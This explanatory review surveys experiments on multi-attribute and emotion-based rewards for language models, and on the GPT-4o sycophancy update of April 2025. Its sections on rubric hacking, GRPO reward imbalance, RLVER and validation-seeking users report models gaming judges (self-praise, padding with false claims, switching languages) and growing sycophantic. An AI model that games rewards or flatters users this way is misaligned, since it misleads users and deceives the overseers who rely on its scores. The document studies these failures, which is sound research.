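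In the fourth test, the models harvested potatoes that regrew faster when more remained in the ground. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many. GPT-4o mini let the stock recover fully, but then took 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation, which was fewer than it could have harvested.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) compares these failures to the paperclip maximiser. The comparison is questionable, because the models were losing the reward they were supposed to maximise. An agent maximising reward would have gone back to the neglected resource, which offered more of it. By the usual definition the behaviour isn't reward hacking either, since the measured reward did not rise.

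The records better fit another of their explanations, that a model starts to continue the pattern of its own earlier answers. The consumption that rose by 5 at a time looks like counting. In one of the harvesting runs, GPT-4o mini's first six answers were 5 and 5, 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and 0 and 10. Having reached the limit, it then repeated 0 and 10 until the end. The models didn't need the earlier steps to do these tasks, so researchers could test this explanation by showing them only the current levels and rewards. If the failures disappeared, the history of answers would be the likely cause.

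It is also hard to tell how common the failures were. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published their logs but chose not to report overall scores. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the problem, because one run may neglect the first resource and another the second, and the failures begin at different times. Counting the runs that ended badly would avoid this.

The models received separate, correct rewards for each objective at every step but still failed to keep the objectives balanced. However, the models only read these rewards as text, and no training algorithm used the rewards to update them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers train models on plain sums of scores, which can make neglecting one objective worthwhile, and they expect curved functions like soft maximin's to work better. Testing this would require training language models on the same separate scores,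 combined by different rules.

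## Experiments with multi-attribute feedback for language models

Several groups have trained language models on separate scores for attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and compared rules for combining the scores. These attributes are not emotions, so the experiments cannot show whether emotional content helps. But the experiments are still the closest large-scale test of vector feedback against scalar feedback, because the rewards have real flaws that a model can exploit and the researchers often checked the results with a gold reward.

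### Two scoring heads on one network

While an ordinary reward model learns from choices between answers, a multi-objective reward model learns from ratings of several attributes and predicts a score for each. For the HelpSteer2 dataset, for example, people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Ratings like these need careful checking, so HelpSteer2 has only about 20,000 samples, while collections of simple choices can have hundreds of thousands.

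Developers first wanted attribute scores mainly because they are easier to interpret and adjust than one overall score. In ArmoRM, a second network sets the weight of each attribute. ODIN scores quality and length separately to target a specific form of reward hacking, in which language models exploit reward models' tendency to favour long answers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, tested whether attribute ratings make a reward model harder to exploit in general. Their model, SMORM, is a language model without its usual output layer. It turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, and two small scoring heads calculate their results from that list. The scalar head gives one overall score, and the attribute head gives one score per attribute. Training reduces the sum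 of two errors:

loss = −log σ(s₁ − s₂) + Σ (predicted rating − human rating)²

Here s₁ is the scalar head's score for the answer people chose, s₂ is its score for the one they rejected, and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The second term adds up the squared errors of the attribute head. Suppose the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one. Suppose also that the attribute head predicts 3.5 for helpfulness where people gave a 4, and predicts every other rating correctly. The loss is then 0.31 + 0.25 = 0.56. Both terms change the shared network, so each head benefits from what the other learns.

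In the main experiment, the scalar head learned from a collection of 80,000 choices. The attribute head learned only from HelpSteer2 answers that were also in that collection, so SMORM had more labels than an ordinary reward model but no additional answers. The researchers then tested the reward models in two ways, using prompts from a second collection. In the first test, they trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, by reinforcement learning on 20,000 of these prompts, without a KL penalty. In the second, called best-of-n selection, the language model wrote up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The gold reward came from a larger reward model trained on all of the second collection.

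| Reward model | Gold score in reinforcement learning | Gold score in best-of-n selection |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fell | Rose modestly |
| GRM, which also trains on generating text | Rose | Fell as selection became stronger |
| Separate scalar and attribute models, scores combined | Rose more than with ODIN or GRM | Lower than with a plain scalar model |
| SMORM, both heads | Rose more than with any other method | Rose more than with any other method |
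| SMORM, scalar head alone | About the same as with both heads | About the same as with both heads |

Attribute scores from a separate model therefore helped in reinforcement learning but made best-of-n selection worse. Zhang and colleagues blame the weakness of the separate attribute model, which had far less data than the scalar one. The two tests may also have different requirements. Best-of-n selection picks from answers that the original model would write anyway, so accurate ranking matters most. Reinforcement learning can move the model towards unusual answers, where a second set of scores may help even if it is not very accurate.

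Training with the plain scalar model produced a familiar failure, in which answers became more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. With SMORM, all five attributes improved. These ratings are weak evidence for SMORM because they came from its own attribute head, but GPT-4o, an outside judge, also favored it. In tests with reward models trained on two other pairs of datasets, GPT-4o preferred the answers of the SMORM-trained policy to those of the policy trained with the plain model on 75.7% and 71.3% of 500 prompts. When the reward models used a larger network, Mistral 7B, the plain one showed no clear hacking on unfamiliar prompts, but SMORM still led to higher gold scores, so its advantage did not always come from preventing hacking.

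### More labels or more scores

In the last row of the table, only the scalar head supplied the reward, so the language model received a single number, as in ordinary training. It did about as well as with both heads. The gain therefore came from richer supervision of the reward model and did not require giving the language model a vector reward.

A likely reason is that the shared network has to represent correctness and coherence in order to predict their ratings, and the scalar head can then use these representations too. Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem. If people's choices and their attribute ratings tend to agree, then

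average attribute score ≥ c × scalar score − ε

for some constants c and ε. With c at 0.5 and ε at 1, a scalar score of 6 would guarantee an average attribute score of at least 2, and a scalar score of 4 would guarantee at least 1. But this is only a minimum. The answer with the lower scalar score could still have the better attributes, and the guarantee means little if ε is large.

The experiment also leaves open whether five ratings are better than one. An easy control would be to train the second head on a single overall rating from the same annotators. If this worked as well, the benefit would come from having ratings in addition to choices, not from dividing quality into attributes.

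The scalar head also helped the attribute head. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The table shows the results with 40,000 choices and HelpSteer2.

| Scores used | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar model | 64.2 | 68.5 |
| SMORM's scalar head | 71.0 | 77.8 |
| Attribute model trained alone | 55.8 | 66.0 |
| SMORM's attribute head | 65.4 | 79.9 |

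The attribute model trained alone did worst with both networks. One problem was that averaging the attributes counts errors about style as much as errors about substance. In some test pairs, both answers had the same style and only one had the right information, so their complexity scores should have been equal. Instead, the difference in complexity had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness. After joint training, these variances were 0.11 and 0.62, and style no longer dominated the total.

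Joint training also reduced the need for expensive ratings. An 8-billion-parameter SMORM scored 90.4 on RewardBench, the same as ArmoRM, which was trained on about 16 times as much data.

### When one reward drowns out another

Training with several rewards can also fail in a way that training with a single reward does not. Most of the recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the language model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its total reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

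Suppose the total is the sum of two independent rewards, with variances of 100 and 1. The variance of the total is 101, so its standard deviation is about 10.05. The correlation of each reward with the total is its own standard deviation divided by this number:

10/10.05 = 0.995 and 1/10.05 = 0.1

A model trained on a quality score that varies between 0 and 100 and a safety score that varies between 0 and 1 could learn almost entirely from the quality score, even if the designer considered both equally important.

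*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this result and proposed a simple remedy. For each reward, it subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation before adding the rewards together. Both rewards in the example then have a variance of 1, their total has a variance of 2, and each has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the total.

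The first test was a toy problem with 50 possible actions and three noisy rewards. The rewards measured roughly the same underlying value, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO gave the noisiest reward the most influence, and learned the other two slowly or not at all. The scaled version improved all three.

A second experiment trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. Under GRPO, a small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With scaling, the scores were 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, rated the GRPO model's translations better than the original model's 35.6% of the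 time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with scaling.

The same thing happened in Chinese, where the researchers also tried fixing the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text in any other language.

| Llama translating into Chinese | Not in Chinese | Preferred to original model | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Preferred to original model, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
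| Original model | 14.7% | – | 14.7% | – |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| GRPO with scaled rewards | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Scaling the rewards worked about as well as repairing the faulty one, and doing both was only slightly better. The advantage of scaling is that the designer doesn't have to know about the loophole beforehand.

This result is still about how to weight a sum of rewards. In a further test, Ichihara and colleagues estimated the scale of each reward before training and kept it fixed. The resulting fixed weights also prevented the hacking, although they performed slightly worse. They note that the right scale can vary between kinds of text, which makes fixed weights less reliable.

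Scaling can also cause problems. If all the answers in a group are almost equally safe, dividing by the tiny standard deviation of their safety scores turns measurement errors into a signal as strong as a real difference in accuracy. Giving every reward equal influence may also be a mistake. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that safety and style probably shouldn't count equally, and that some rewards deserve more trust than others. In a test where a quality reward favoured longer answers and a length reward favoured shorter ones, the scaled method barely changed either score. They consider this the best outcome for conflicting rewards, but it also means the model learned very little.

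### Limits, conditions and turns

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that giving a more important attribute a larger weight often fails to make a model prioritize it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for keeping the response under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Staying under the limit was easier but counted as much as a correct answer, as format did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how many responses were too long. That number clearly rose only when the weight fell to a quarter.

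A gated rule worked better, giving the point for length only if the answer is also correct. A short correct answer then gets 2, a long correct answer gets 1, and every wrong answer gets 0. Liu and colleagues tried both rules with ordinary GRPO and with GDPO, which, like MO-GRPO, scales each reward before adding it. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Too long |
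|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Sum, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gate, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gate, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Of the four trained versions, only the one using the gate with scaled rewards became more accurate than the model had been before training, and its training still removed most of the excessive length. All four versions used the same information, namely whether the answer was correct and how long the response was, so the gain came from how the researchers combined the rewards into one number.

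Constrained preference training is a more gradual way to set priorities. Like the driving systems that limit average fear, it aims for as much helpfulness as possible while keeping average harm below a limit. During training, the reward is usually

helpfulness − λ × (harm − limit)

where λ rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. At any moment this is a weighted sum, but the algorithm finds the weight. Zhang and colleagues criticise such methods as often unstable, because the results depend heavily on the settings.

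Another approach keeps the attributes separate. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with checklists for grading each answer. They sorted the checklist items into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality, and trained on one group at a time. Averaged over five runs, the final scores were higher than with training on the weighted sum of all items: 0.576 versus 0.556 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 0.716 versus 0.690 for 4 billion, 0.761 versus 0.750 for 8 billion, and 0.788 versus 0.762 for 14 billion.

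Lan and colleagues attribute the gain to variance. Averaging several attributes partly cancels out their differences, so good and mediocre answers get similar scores. The variance within a group of answers was 0.10 for the weighted sum and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate attributes. Variance can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which stretches a narrow range of scores back out. The order of the groups also affected the results.

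The method resembles the changing proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but Lan's order is fixed, so it does not adjust to whichever attribute is most neglected. Lan and colleagues also describe a version that searches for the best next group. Both versions use a scalar reward at every step. Because the final test was another HealthBench checklist, it cannot show whether the models learned to give better answers or to satisfy checklists.

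### Checklists as rewards

Checklists of this kind, also called rubrics, became a common source of rewards in 2025 and 2026 for tasks without a single correct answer. The reward is usually a weighted sum like the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. *Rubrics as Rewards* reported that the best version of its method improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% in relative terms over a judge that gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

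Another experiment in the same paper helps explain why. It trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, varied the information given to the judge, and tested the models on 1,000 other prompts. In every version, the judge ended by giving one overall score.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist written by an AI without the reference answer | 32.0% |
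| A checklist written by an AI with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A checklist written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. The checklist added about four more points, even though it was based on the same reference. It helped because it listed what the judge should look for. The model being trained again needed only a single number. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether an answer was concise, did worse than checklists written for each question.

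HealthBench also uses checklists, so it may favour models trained with them. But *Rubrics as Rewards* also found a gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. That gain is harder to explain by skill at satisfying checklists.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) looked separately for judges that apply a checklist wrongly and checklists that leave something out. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies checked the results, and the researchers counted a newly awarded point as undeserved if all three rejected it.

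With the weak judge, the share of newly earned points that were undeserved rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These figures are probably underestimates, because a point counted as undeserved only if all three models rejected it.

Using a strong judge didn't solve the second problem. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

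The contents of the checklists may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to items that an answer could satisfy by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion items that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance items it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is only a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would help. Still, the checklists are a clear example of feedback that has many signals but gives little weight to avoiding errors or unwanted content.

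This also matters when choosing affect-like signals, since fear and disgust mostly help an animal know what to avoid. A signal for false or dangerous content could fill part of the gap. But it would not need to resemble an emotion, and a judge would still have to recognise the falsehood.

### Judges with the same blind spots

In an ensemble, researchers train several reward models and use their average score or the lowest one. Averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share. In a 2023 paper, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

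Zhang and colleagues also tested an ensemble of three reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble scored 0.3 to 2.8 points higher on RewardBench than a single plain model, while SMORM's scalar head gained 3.5 to 9.3 points. Three models trained on the same choices are likely to learn the same biases, whereas attribute ratings add new information. But RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, so these scores don't directly measure how well an ensemble holds up when answers are optimized to score highly on it.

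Different judges can also make the same kinds of mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved points into three types. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of an item, for example by giving one of two required facts. In about 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it hadn't stated. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted something that was only related to what the item asked for. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of both judges' mistakes.

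They conclude that these failures reflect a general limit of checking answers against checklists. The evidence is suggestive, but both judges come from OpenAI and may have had similar training. Judges can also make the same types of mistake on different answers, in which case averaging their scores would still help. A direct test would measure how often both judges wrongly accept the same answer, before and after training a model against one of them.

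Even the three frontier models could share blind spots. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided relying on a better judge by planting known biases in the reward. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, a special format, a blessing or praise for itself. Because the researchers knew the flaw, they could see when the model began to exploit it.

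A small Qwen model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. Training without a bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Hacking began after 68 to 478 training steps, and tended to begin sooner when good answers were already more likely to have the rewarded feature. In instruction-following tasks, for example, the model began exploiting the bonus for certain words after 116 steps. Self-praise was at first more common in poor answers, and the model took 478 steps to begin exploiting that bonus.

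This weakens the case for adding signals that all track quality. A flaw that usually accompanies good answers is hard to notice in ordinary data, and training finds this kind of flaw first. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes another weakness, in which a judge still marks an item as met after researchers delete the part of the answer that met it.

### Changing the checklist during training

If a model exploits a checklist because the same items earn points at every step, a designer can vary the items. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the items at each training step. They scored all the answers in a group on the same remaining items to keep the scores comparable. They trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the gold judge on new sets of questions.

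When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with the full checklist, its gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps. It then fell, while the training judge's score on the same questions rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% after 600 steps. The table below shows the peak and the average over the last 200 steps.

| Items removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
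|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Randomly removing items slowed the decline but barely raised the peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have produced a much better model than training with random removal for all 600 steps.

The method also works less well if several items ask for nearly the same thing, because they don't provide separate signals. If three items reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so a model that opens every answer with a neat summary will still usually earn points for it. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar items and removed them together, which raised the gold score further. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a checklist's defects before training starts,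 an approach that could be combined with random removal.

The training judge can't show when to stop training, because its score keeps rising, and frequent checks by stronger models are expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper measure that uses the language model itself. They showed it the checklist, let it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the checklist. As long as this likelihood moves closer to what it is with the checklist, the model is still learning to do without the checklist what it can already do with it. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the frontier models' score.

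## Training language models on emotional reactions

A developer can reward a model for how its answer makes someone feel, instead of using a checklist to score what the answer contains. This looks like a more direct way to teach the model kindness.

Robotics researchers tried this on a small scale long before chatbots were common. In Broekens's 2007 grid-world experiment, a program turned a person's facial expressions into extra reward or punishment, which sped up a simulated robot's learning. The expressions helped because they gave the robot information about how well it was doing at a task other than changing the person's mood. A chatbot that comforts people, however, is supposed to change their mood, so it can earn a high score by improving the mood without addressing the problem behind it.

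The usual training on annotators' choices does not measure the user's mood. As Li and colleagues point out, the model learns which comforting phrases annotators rate highly but gets no feedback on whether those phrases comforted anyone.

### A simulated user's mood as the reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) replaced the annotators with simulated users. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays each user based on a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden wish, such as wanting somebody to listen. After every reply, it writes down the user's private thoughts, adjusts an emotion score between 0 and 100, and answers in character. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and stops early if the score falls to 0. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

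RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards, but "verifiable" means less here than it does in mathematics, where a program can check a sum against the right answer. The emotion reward is a score based on one language model's estimate of what a fictional person would feel. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that these scores correlate strongly with results from a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships.

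They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 500 scenarios. The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, average final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Emotional support, conversations that ended below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Everyday chat, average final emotion score | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 |
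| Programming | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

The trained model came close to the 82.4 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger system, scored on emotional support, and it lost little of its other abilities. However, the scores in the first three rows come from the same kind of simulated user that supplied the reward, though in new scenarios, so they are closer to a proxy score than to a gold one.

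Wang and colleagues checked for one kind of gaming, earning higher scores just by writing more, and did not find it. They also tracked how the model raised its score. Praise and deeper empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. This may be what an upset person needs, but a model that had learned to flatter would show a similar pattern.

The ordinary simulated user was also fairly easy to please, and sometimes responded well to general encouragement that did not serve its goal. A stricter version responded well to 33% of a standard set of replies, compared with 52% for the ordinary one. Training with the stricter version gave worse results, even when the researchers tested both models on strict users. The model trained with it scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the model trained with the ordinary version. The researchers suspect that a model that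 rarely pleases the simulated user gets too little feedback to learn from. If so, making simulated users harder to flatter could also make them less useful for training.

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested trained models on simulated users who manipulate, escalate or demand unconditional validation. One trained model scored 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. Training had taught the model to produce replies that improve a simulated user's mood, but the two models did not differ significantly on a separate measure of how well a model follows the user's changing emotions.

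### Users who want to hear that they are right

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked what a model learns from users who privately seek validation. They report that these users make up 24.6% of the 500 in the training scenarios. Among them, 66 want the chatbot to agree that they are not at fault, and 57 want sincere praise for what they did.

The model usually has no direct information about what a user wants. In training, it could learn to infer which users want validation and agree only with them, or it could become more likely to agree with everyone. To find out which happens, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with the share of validation-seekers set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% and 50%. They then gave the models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half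 of the posters to be at fault, and Zhang and colleagues used these verdicts as a gold standard independent of the reward.

Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seekers left that share at 34% to 36%. Each 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the mix raised the share by 3 to 4 points.

Asking for honesty did little to limit the rise in wrongful endorsement. Across the six models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, wrongful endorsement rose by 11 points for posters who wrote "Please be honest with me" and asked for a direct answer, and by 13 points for posters who made no request.

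The models had not lost the ability to tell who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues showed this with signal-detection theory, which separates how well somebody distinguishes two groups from how readily they say yes. The two quantities are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of blameless posters the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. The original model endorsed 61% and 34%, which gives a d′ of 0.69 and a c of 0.07. A model that endorsed 73% and 47% would have the same d′, but its c would be −0.27. It would separate the two groups equally well and simply set a lower bar for both. The trained models moved in roughly this way. As the share of validation-seekers grew, c fell clearly and d′ stayed level or rose slightly.

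The fault in this experiment's reward was treating a better mood as the goal, not the usual kind of measurement error. The simulated users did "feel" better when the model took their side, and the score recorded that.

Telling the model during training what each user wanted did not help either. It endorsed at least 96% of the people who asked for validation, guilty or not, and became stricter with the rest. Zhang and colleagues compare this with earlier experiments by Marcus Williams and others, in which a model trained on user feedback learned to single out susceptible users when it could see their traits.

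Common tests would not have revealed the change. The trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original on a standard sycophancy benchmark, and their scores on a test of emotional intelligence showed no pattern. Five of six usable empathy-trained models from other groups also endorsed more at-fault posters who asked for honesty than their originals did, though these models differ from their originals in many ways. The controlled experiments used simulated users and mostly one small model, so the size of the effect with real people is unknown.

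### Several scores for one person's feelings

Some designers find a single mood score too crude and have split it up. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks how upset the simulated user is and how much the user trusts the model. Its score averages how far each has moved towards a realistic good or bad outcome for that scenario. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means no change in the user's state. The score still rose, from −23.7 to +16.6, when the user was simulated by another company's model that had not supplied the reward. The Qwen model's score on a difficult mathematics competition fell from 70.0 to 67.9.

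The second axis may have had little to do with this gain. Zhu and colleagues did not report a version with one axis, but when they removed the feedback after each turn and rewarded only the final state, the score reached just −4.9. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the model earlier feedback on which replies had helped.

In some of the scenarios, a user pushes the model to do something it shouldn't, and the model has to refuse without making the user angrier. All 15 models tested scored below zero on these scenarios, and training raised the small Qwen model's score from −21.4 to only +0.2. Neither axis directly records whether the model refused, so a model that gave in might score well by leaving the user calmer and more trusting.

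*MICA* (2026) uses three numbers to represent how much the user needs to be understood, to receive warmth and to get help moving forward. A reply earns reward by bringing these numbers closer to zero, as in models of homeostatic drives, except that the needs are the user's rather than the agent's own. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three similar dimensions but changes their weights at every turn, so that warmth counts most when the user is in distress and practical help counts most once they ask what to do.

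*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared reward weights that shift with the user's emotional state against fixed weights. Its simulator gives one score for emotional relief and another for cognitive growth, such as seeing a problem differently. The weight on growth is highest when the user is moderately aroused and falls when the user is very agitated or very flat, because people in those states are less open to advice.

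| Training | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|
| None | 58.9 |
| RLVER | 66.9 |
| Two rewards, fixed equal weights | 74.5 |
| Two rewards, weights that follow the user's needs | 79.1 |

With the same two scores, shifting weights did 4.6 points better than equal weights, so this gain came from how the scores were combined. But rewarding relief alone, within the same training method, also did better than equal weights, so adding a second signal with poorly chosen weights was worse than leaving it out. Most of the 12-point lead over RLVER therefore came from other differences in training, such as judging each reply by its effect over the next two turns.

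When one score improves and the other gets worse, the method switches to equal weights. This still lets a gain in one make up for harm to the other, though Bo and colleagues say it prevents that. For example, a soothing reply that raises relief by 10 and lowers growth by 4 gets a reward of 5 − 2 = 3, so training makes it more likely. Taking the lower of the two changes would give −4. The choice of rule matters because flattery probably follows the same pattern, feeling pleasant now but harming judgment.

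Four annotators compared whole conversations and preferred the new model to RLVER on most of the qualities they rated. None of these experiments tested whether a trained model still tells people when they are in the wrong.

### Emotion as a check on finished text

*RLVER* and its successors include emotion in the reward. *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025) instead leaves the language model unchanged and inspects its text afterwards. Chang proposes this as an alternative to training on human feedback, partly because such training is prone to reward hacking.

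The framework copies a division of government. The language model writes, a second component called DIKE sets limits on behaviour, and a third called ERIS argues against DIKE's decisions on behalf of other cultures and contexts. DIKE judges a text by its emotions, which it places on seven scales, such as one that runs from terror through calm to heroism. It learns how emotions go with behaviour in four steps:

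1. GPT-4 rewrites each document in a collection in seven styles, for example from despair to joy.
2. GPT-4 lists the main emotions in every version.
3. The program counts how often each emotion occurs in each style.
4. It compares the emotions in a new document with these counts and picks the closest style.

If the style falls outside the range an administrator allows, DIKE proposes a milder version and ERIS challenges it. Their debate starts at a "contentiousness" of 90%, which the program divides by 1.2 before each round until it drops below 10%, allowing 12 rounds.

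The tests are much narrower than the design. Chang had planned to use hate speech, but GPT-4 and Gemini refused to process it, so the experiments use love letters. On 24 test letters, DIKE classified the style 11.3 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4 did without examples, a difference of about three letters. The correct answers were averages of ratings from five students, Gemini and GPT-4 itself. A fairer comparison would have included some of the rewritten letters as examples for GPT-4.

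Letters in the despairing style often also contained love and joy, so a single scale from negative to positive would describe them badly. Chang gives only examples of correcting harmful text, and does not test for reward hacking or whether a model could learn to write harmful text in a calm tone. The paper's illustration suggests that it might, since the program makes a hostile statement about immigrants acceptable mainly by changing its wording.

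### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27 the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

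OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much that data contributed.

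A small example shows how an informative signal can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 7 on the primary reward and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 5 and 8. If w is the weight on feedback and 1 − w the weight on the primary reward, the totals are

candid: 7 − 3w

flattering: 5 + 3w

Training favours the candid answer as long as w, the weight on the thumbs signal, is below one third, and favours flattery above that. Adding the thumbs signal gives the designer more information and makes neither signal less accurate, but the weights have a fixed total, so giving it more influence leaves less for the primary reward. Engineers could have kept the thumbs data out of the reward, so that the model wasn't rewarded for popular answers, and still used it to find bad ones, since OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

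OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because several of them also relied on users' approval. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users liked it, as expected of a model trained to earn their approval. The other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

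In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let people choose among several personalities. In its second statement, which focused on the release process, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good, and invite some users to try new versions early. Most of these measures improve the checks on a reward but don't settle how to combine the signals within it.

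### Feelings that the system has shaped

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is a more basic problem than badly chosen weights. People use their emotions to notice what matters and to decide what they want, so a system that optimises those emotions changes the standard by which its users judge it. One result, which the paper calls affective self-alienation, is that over months a person's emotional responses come to reflect the system's influence more than the person's own history, although they still feel authentic. Somebody who has gradually stopped caring about a friendship may not notice the loss, because caring is what would have drawn their attention to it.

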